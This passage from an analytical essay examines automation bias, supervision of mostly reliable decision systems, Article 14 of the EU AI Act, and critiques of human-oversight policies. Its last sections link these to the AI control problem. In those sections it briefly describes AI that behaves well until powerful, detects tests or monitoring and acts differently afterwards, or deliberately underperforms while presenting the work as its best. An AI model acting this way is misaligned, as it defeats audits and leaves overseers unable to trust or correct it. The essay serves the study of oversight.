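The two standards can classify the same system very differently. Suppose a diagnostic system gets 80 out of 100 hard cases right, while doctors working alone get 40 right. It easily passes the comparative standard, so under the authors' table it could work alone. But it also gets 20 cases wrong, so by the other standard it is the kind of mostly reliable system they call dangerous to supervise. Supervision might not help much anyway, because a doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would bring accuracy back down to 40%.

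Counting errors also ignores how bad they are. The authors' graph shows the danger of complacency fading as the machine's reliability approaches the threshold. Suppose a person makes ten errors in 100 cases, each doing one unit of harm, and a machine makes a single error that does 20 units. The machine is ten times as reliable but does twice the harm, and its errors are so rare that a supervisor is unlikely to be looking for them. The authors take severity into account at the start by limiting their rule to high-stakes decisions, but the threshold itself does not depend on it. Their accident claims example succeeds largely because the system's designers made its errors mild, which is itself a remedy and perhaps a more useful one than the threshold.

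### Keeping a supervisor alert

Whatever the authors advise, many organisations will have people monitoring mostly reliable tools. The paper considers several ways to make those people more careful, including accountability. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found less automation bias among participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues infer that audits and random checks could help. However, the study did not settle whether accountability also reduces complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey considered its results inconclusive.

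The authors find catch trials, in which managers plant errors on purpose, particularly promising. They regard these as a covert form of option (a), because the planted errors make a good system seem less reliable. They also worry that caseworkers might dismiss odd-looking cases as "probably not real". This could become a serious problem with accident claims. ACC would have to plant six or seven errors a week for its checkers to meet one in every 100 claims, which is more than 50 for every genuine error they found. Planting fewer could still help ACC estimate how many errors its checkers miss. If they caught only a third of the planted errors, the true number of genuine errors would probably be nearer 21 than 7.

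Adding a second supervisor is less promising, since people tend to put in less effort when they share a task. Training has had mixed results. Practice does not remove complacency, and briefing people on the risks of working with automation has not reduced automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey suggested teaching people how to divide their attention, but Zerilli and colleagues knew of no research confirming that this works.

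In 2019 the authors also doubted warnings, such as the list the Wisconsin Supreme Court required for judges who use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In the more hopeful 2024 guide, Zerilli and colleagues report emerging evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about the relatively low accuracy of risk tools may counteract some automation bias. This need not contradict the older result, because a warning that a particular tool is often wrong gives a judge a reason to check it, while a general briefing on human weakness doesn't address the case at hand.

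The guide, based on a survey of 35 systematic reviews, keeps the six principles almost unchanged as a checklist for officials who buy AI systems. It also covers "cognitive forcing", designs that make users pay attention. The 2019 paper considered a similar rule, that people form their own judgement before consulting the algorithm, but its authors remarked that this comes close to telling people not to use it. Cognitive forcing has a comparable drawback, since users may like a design less the more attention it demands. An agency that chooses tools by staff satisfaction could easily end up with ones that encourage over-reliance.

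Explanations have had uneven results in newer experiments. Pharmer and colleagues had students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid whose advice was right in 28 of 32 cases. In an earlier study with a similar aid, participants had followed the advice 71% of the time, less often than its accuracy warranted. When the researchers explained beforehand what the aid took into account, participants followed it more and steered more safely. In a second experiment, showing participants the aid's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit. The first result is hard to interpret because the researchers compared separate experiments and had also changed the aid to account for the rules of navigation. The students' problem was also too little trust in good advice, the opposite of complacency, so an explanation that helped them could make a complacent supervisor more complacent.

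## What does the argument mean for human oversight rules and for the AI control problem?

The European Union's AI Act relies on the kind of supervisor that Zerilli and colleagues expect to fail. Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

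- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- "remain aware" of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

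None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including the section that contains Article 14, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Certain systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to *AI Act update* from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

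The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias comes closest to the paper's argument. But awareness is a weak remedy, because briefing people about the bias has not reduced it in experiments. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, also report that people may over-rely on a system they have little trust in when the task is demanding or the output is hard to verify. Warning them would not give them more time or make the output easier to check.

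### Who may overrule the machine?

The power to override conflicts with the paper more directly. Under Zerilli and colleagues' principle of complementarity, the person should be "effectively barred" from interfering with the machine's outputs. Suppose an AI system assesses one part of a benefit claim and a caseworker decides the rest. The caseworker could not change the system's assessment, but Article 14 requires that somebody be able to. An agency could satisfy both by giving that power to a separate team, because the Act lets organisations choose their overseers. But that team would have to monitor a system that is nearly always right, which Zerilli and colleagues say people do badly.

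The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of making a machine hard to overrule. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), uses the case to warn against assuming that people and machines will complement each other. Boeing had an automatic system adjust the aircraft's stabiliser and left the situations that needed judgement to the pilots. When the system unexpectedly pushed the nose down, pilots who had been told too little about it struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Zerilli and his co-authors could reply that their rule would never have let such an unreliable system work unmonitored. But Boeing had assumed that the system could handle its part, and an organisation that overrates its machine in this way will also bar the people who could have corrected it from intervening.

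"Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" advises running better-than-human systems with "no human in the loop", but also assumes that effective human control is always desirable. These positions are consistent only if people can control a system without controlling each decision. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. New Zealand's accident compensation agency no longer controls each automatic acceptance, but it can change the threshold, check a sample or switch the system off. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly an error does harm. The agency can correct a wrongly accepted claim after a monthly audit, but a driverless car that misreads a junction may crash before anyone can intervene.

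### Oversight as an excuse

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. He objects that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. The second objection resembles the Otago group's fear of a "regulatory placebo", but Green explains in more detail how the placebo works. When critics call a tool inaccurate or unfair, the agency replies that a person makes the final decision. This weakens the criticism without improving the tool, and if the tool later does harm, the agency can blame that person.

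In Green's main example, police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors responsible for choosing the system. The EDPS also warns against scapegoating supervisors and recommends asking why the organisation's procedures let the error through.

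Green also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling that required warnings about COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. The court let judges consider the scores, but upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. The tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to buy it if scores may only accompany sentences that judges would have given without them.

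European data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The restriction discourages the arrangement that Zerilli and his co-authors recommend for better-than-human systems, and gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. Green reports that some official guidance tries to prevent this by treating decisions as automated if the person agrees with the machine too often.

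How often a supervisor agrees with a tool is a poor measure of the supervisor's attention. The EDPS mentions an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a perfect supervisor will agree with it 95 times, but so will one who overrules five correct outputs and approves all five wrong ones. Planted errors would distinguish the two supervisors. The EDPS describes this method in use in X-ray screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells the screeners which ones they missed.

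Green's evidence that people supervise badly is broader than the paper's, because it covers people overriding algorithms as well as trusting them. London police greatly overestimated how often a live facial recognition system was right, which fits automation bias. But American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and Green counts this as a failure of oversight too. Whether those overrides were mistakes depends partly on how many people one thinks courts should detain before trial, but they were not complacency. A law that only warns supervisors against trusting machines could encourage more such overrides.

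Green proposes that agencies justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight of it, give evidence that the oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. He sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and by how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm may decide alone, as the 2019 paper also recommends. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide even if the algorithm is good, and they should not use a poor algorithm at all. This would rule out many tools for predicting reoffending that Zerilli and his co-authors would allow with caution.

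### What the supervisor's employer wants

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, grouped into those about the technology, how people interact with it and how people behave. Many of its points are familiar from human factors research, and it quotes Bainbridge on the monitor's "impossible task". Others concern the role of the supervisor's employer, which the 2019 paper barely discusses. Polish employment offices, for example, used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The advisers rarely intervened, which could look like automation bias, but some of them may not have trusted the algorithm.

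The EDPS also describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't designed to do so. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A legal power to override the system does little to help applicants if the overseer doesn't want to use it.

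The requirement to interpret outputs correctly may also have less effect than it seems. In an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS cites, wrong treatment recommendations did the most damage when they came with simple explanations. The rule that two people must "separately" confirm a biometric match looks better designed. People tend to make less effort when they share a task, but the EDPS notes that reviewers who don't know each other's verdicts are less likely to copy one another.

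### Why keep a person at all?

Most of this concerns whether a supervisor catches errors, but Green gives other reasons to want a human decision-maker. Public policies often have conflicting aims, so officials have to weigh them in each case. Algorithms apply fixed rules and can't adapt to a situation that nobody foresaw. People also need to know about a decision and be able to inspect and challenge it, and they may find it dehumanising to have a machine judge them. A system could be more accurate than officials on average and still have all these problems.

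The argument about unusual cases is probably the hardest for Zerilli and his co-authors to answer. A system that outperforms humans on average can still produce poor results for the few people whose circumstances differ most from past cases. Designers could have the system pass such cases to staff, as the accident claims system does with complex claims. But the EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that systems will do this reliably, since they often fail to detect cases they can't handle.

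Accountability and the right to challenge a decision require someone who can give reasons, and an official who approves whatever appears on the screen cannot give any. A person who hears appeals may be more useful than one who watches every decision. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. Someone who monitors them all finds one error in every 100 cases. If 5 of the 10 wronged people appeal, along with 15 people whose decisions were correct, the reviewer finds an error in one appeal out of four, and the applicants help by pointing to the evidence. Finding errors this often should keep the reviewer much more alert. Green objects that appeals are slow, that they burden people already harmed, and that many of those people don't know how to complain. In the example, five wronged people get no remedy, so an agency would still need to check some decisions that nobody appeals.

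### When deference is unlawful

Public law already requires officials to exercise any discretion that a statute gives them. An official "fetters" that discretion by blindly applying a policy, and improperly delegates it by letting someone without authority decide. In slides from the May 2019 talk, Zerilli and colleagues apply both ideas to algorithms, quoting the legal scholar Marion Oswald. In her view, staff who rely unthinkingly on an in-house algorithm could be fettering their discretion, and those who rely on an outside company's algorithm could be delegating it illegally. In the 2024 guide, Zerilli and colleagues write that such reliance "probably" breaches these principles in the UK.

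Kazim and Tomlinson agree that an official who follows a computer's prompt without reflection could be fettering a discretion. They add that the official might have ignored relevant considerations or failed to make proper inquiries. They cite a 1970 English case on fettering, in which a housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because, in effect, the wrong minister had decided. A risk score could take the place of the agriculture minister, but as of 2023 the courts had not applied these principles to automation bias. The 2024 guide looked at six other countries and found that automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of them.

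Proof may be one obstacle, because an official who agreed with a score after careful thought and one who merely clicked "approve" can leave the same record. Failure to inquire might be easier to prove, for example if computer logs show that nobody opened the file.

The guide's advice also raises a legal problem. It warns officials against surrendering their judgement, but it repeats the principle that operators should be "effectively barred" from interfering with the machine's outputs. If the law gives an official discretion over the machine's part of the decision, the official cannot exercise it while barred from interfering. Complementarity is safest legally when the machine's part requires no discretion, such as checking that a form is complete. Otherwise, the legislature has to authorise the machine. Australia has done this for immigration, where a provision quoted in Zerilli and colleagues'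 slides lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Such a law removes the objection about delegation but does not improve the decisions.

### The AI control problem

The 2019 paper does not discuss the AI control problem. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) presents it as the problem of getting a machine far more capable than its makers to serve their interests. Testing the machine first may not help, because a machine with other goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to pursue them openly. Bostrom considers two kinds of remedy: limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) concentrates on the second. In Chin and colleagues' summary, the central challenge is matching the machine's objectives to human values, not the machine's intelligence.

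The paper's control problem arises when human supervisors miss a machine's ordinary mistakes, many of which they could correct if they stayed alert and understood its outputs. The AI control problem arises from faults in the machine's objectives, and even an alert supervisor may be unable to control it. The paper's definition of meaningful human control covers both problems, since it requires the system to behave as its operators wish and the operators to be able to correct it. Zerilli and his co-authors largely take the first condition for granted and ask why the second fails, while Bostrom and Russell ask how anyone could meet the first.

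The two problems also differ in whether the machine may hide its errors. A risk score can be wrong in ways that are hard to see, but the tool does not try to conceal its errors and works the same way during an audit as at any other time, so random checks can measure its reliability. A system that recognised tests could pass every check and still act differently afterwards. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of monitoring, and changing behaviour in response to it, among the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control. An AI system that deliberately did poor work on some tasks while presenting it as its best would mislead a supervisor who relied on its past record.

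Greater capability therefore has opposite effects in the two accounts. Zerilli and his co-authors think the danger fades once a machine becomes nearly perfect, and they would then let it work alone, whereas Bostrom thinks a more capable machine with the wrong goals is more dangerous and harder to correct. The accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the paper is about reliability, meaning whether a machine does its task correctly, and a very capable machine can still be unreliable in that sense. But the better-than-human rule depends on a track record, which is good evidence only if the machine keeps behaving as it did when people measured it. We can reasonably assume that of an accident claims model, but not of the machines Bostrom had in mind.

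Both problems arise for Bainbridge's supervisor, who has to judge decisions made by a machine that was installed because it decides better. This supervision can fail even if the person isn't complacent and the machine isn't hostile. Chin and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for them to follow. The person is overwhelmed and does nothing, a failure that the designers could have predicted.

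Complacency could also weaken Russell's remedy, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do, including whether they switch the machine off. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, but it learns little from a supervisor who approves everything without looking. It might even treat the approval as evidence that it had done what the supervisor wanted.

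### Giving up control by not checking

People can also lose control of AI systems by ceasing to oversee them, either because they trust the systems or because the decisions are too fast or complex to check. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, calls this "passive" loss of control. The panel based this concern partly on research into automation bias, so the paper's control problem is one way passive loss of control could happen.

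Chin and colleagues make a similar point more generally. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, with AI far below superintelligence, and such losses have long been possible. Achieving a goal requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop fails at sensing when a supervisor is complacent, and at intervention when a supervisor notices an error but has no power to correct it. The definition is so broad that a farmer who can't cook his harvest also lacks control, which makes it less useful for deciding which losses matter. But it explains how an agency could keep full legal authority over a tool and still lose control of what the tool is for.

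The 2019 paper considers one decision at a time, but passive loss of control could build up over many. An agency might reasonably hand one task after another to a system that outperforms its staff. Each handover could pass the better-than-human test while the staff gradually lost the skills they would need to take the work back or to notice that the system's goals no longer matched the agency's. Chin and colleagues describe related work by Kulveit and others (2025), who argue that economies, cultures and states could drift away from human preferences through many such small steps. The evidence for complacency comes from individuals at screens, mostly over hours or months, and cannot show whether whole institutions would drift. An agency could guard against such drift by having staff regularly decide some cases without the system, even when the system is better at them.
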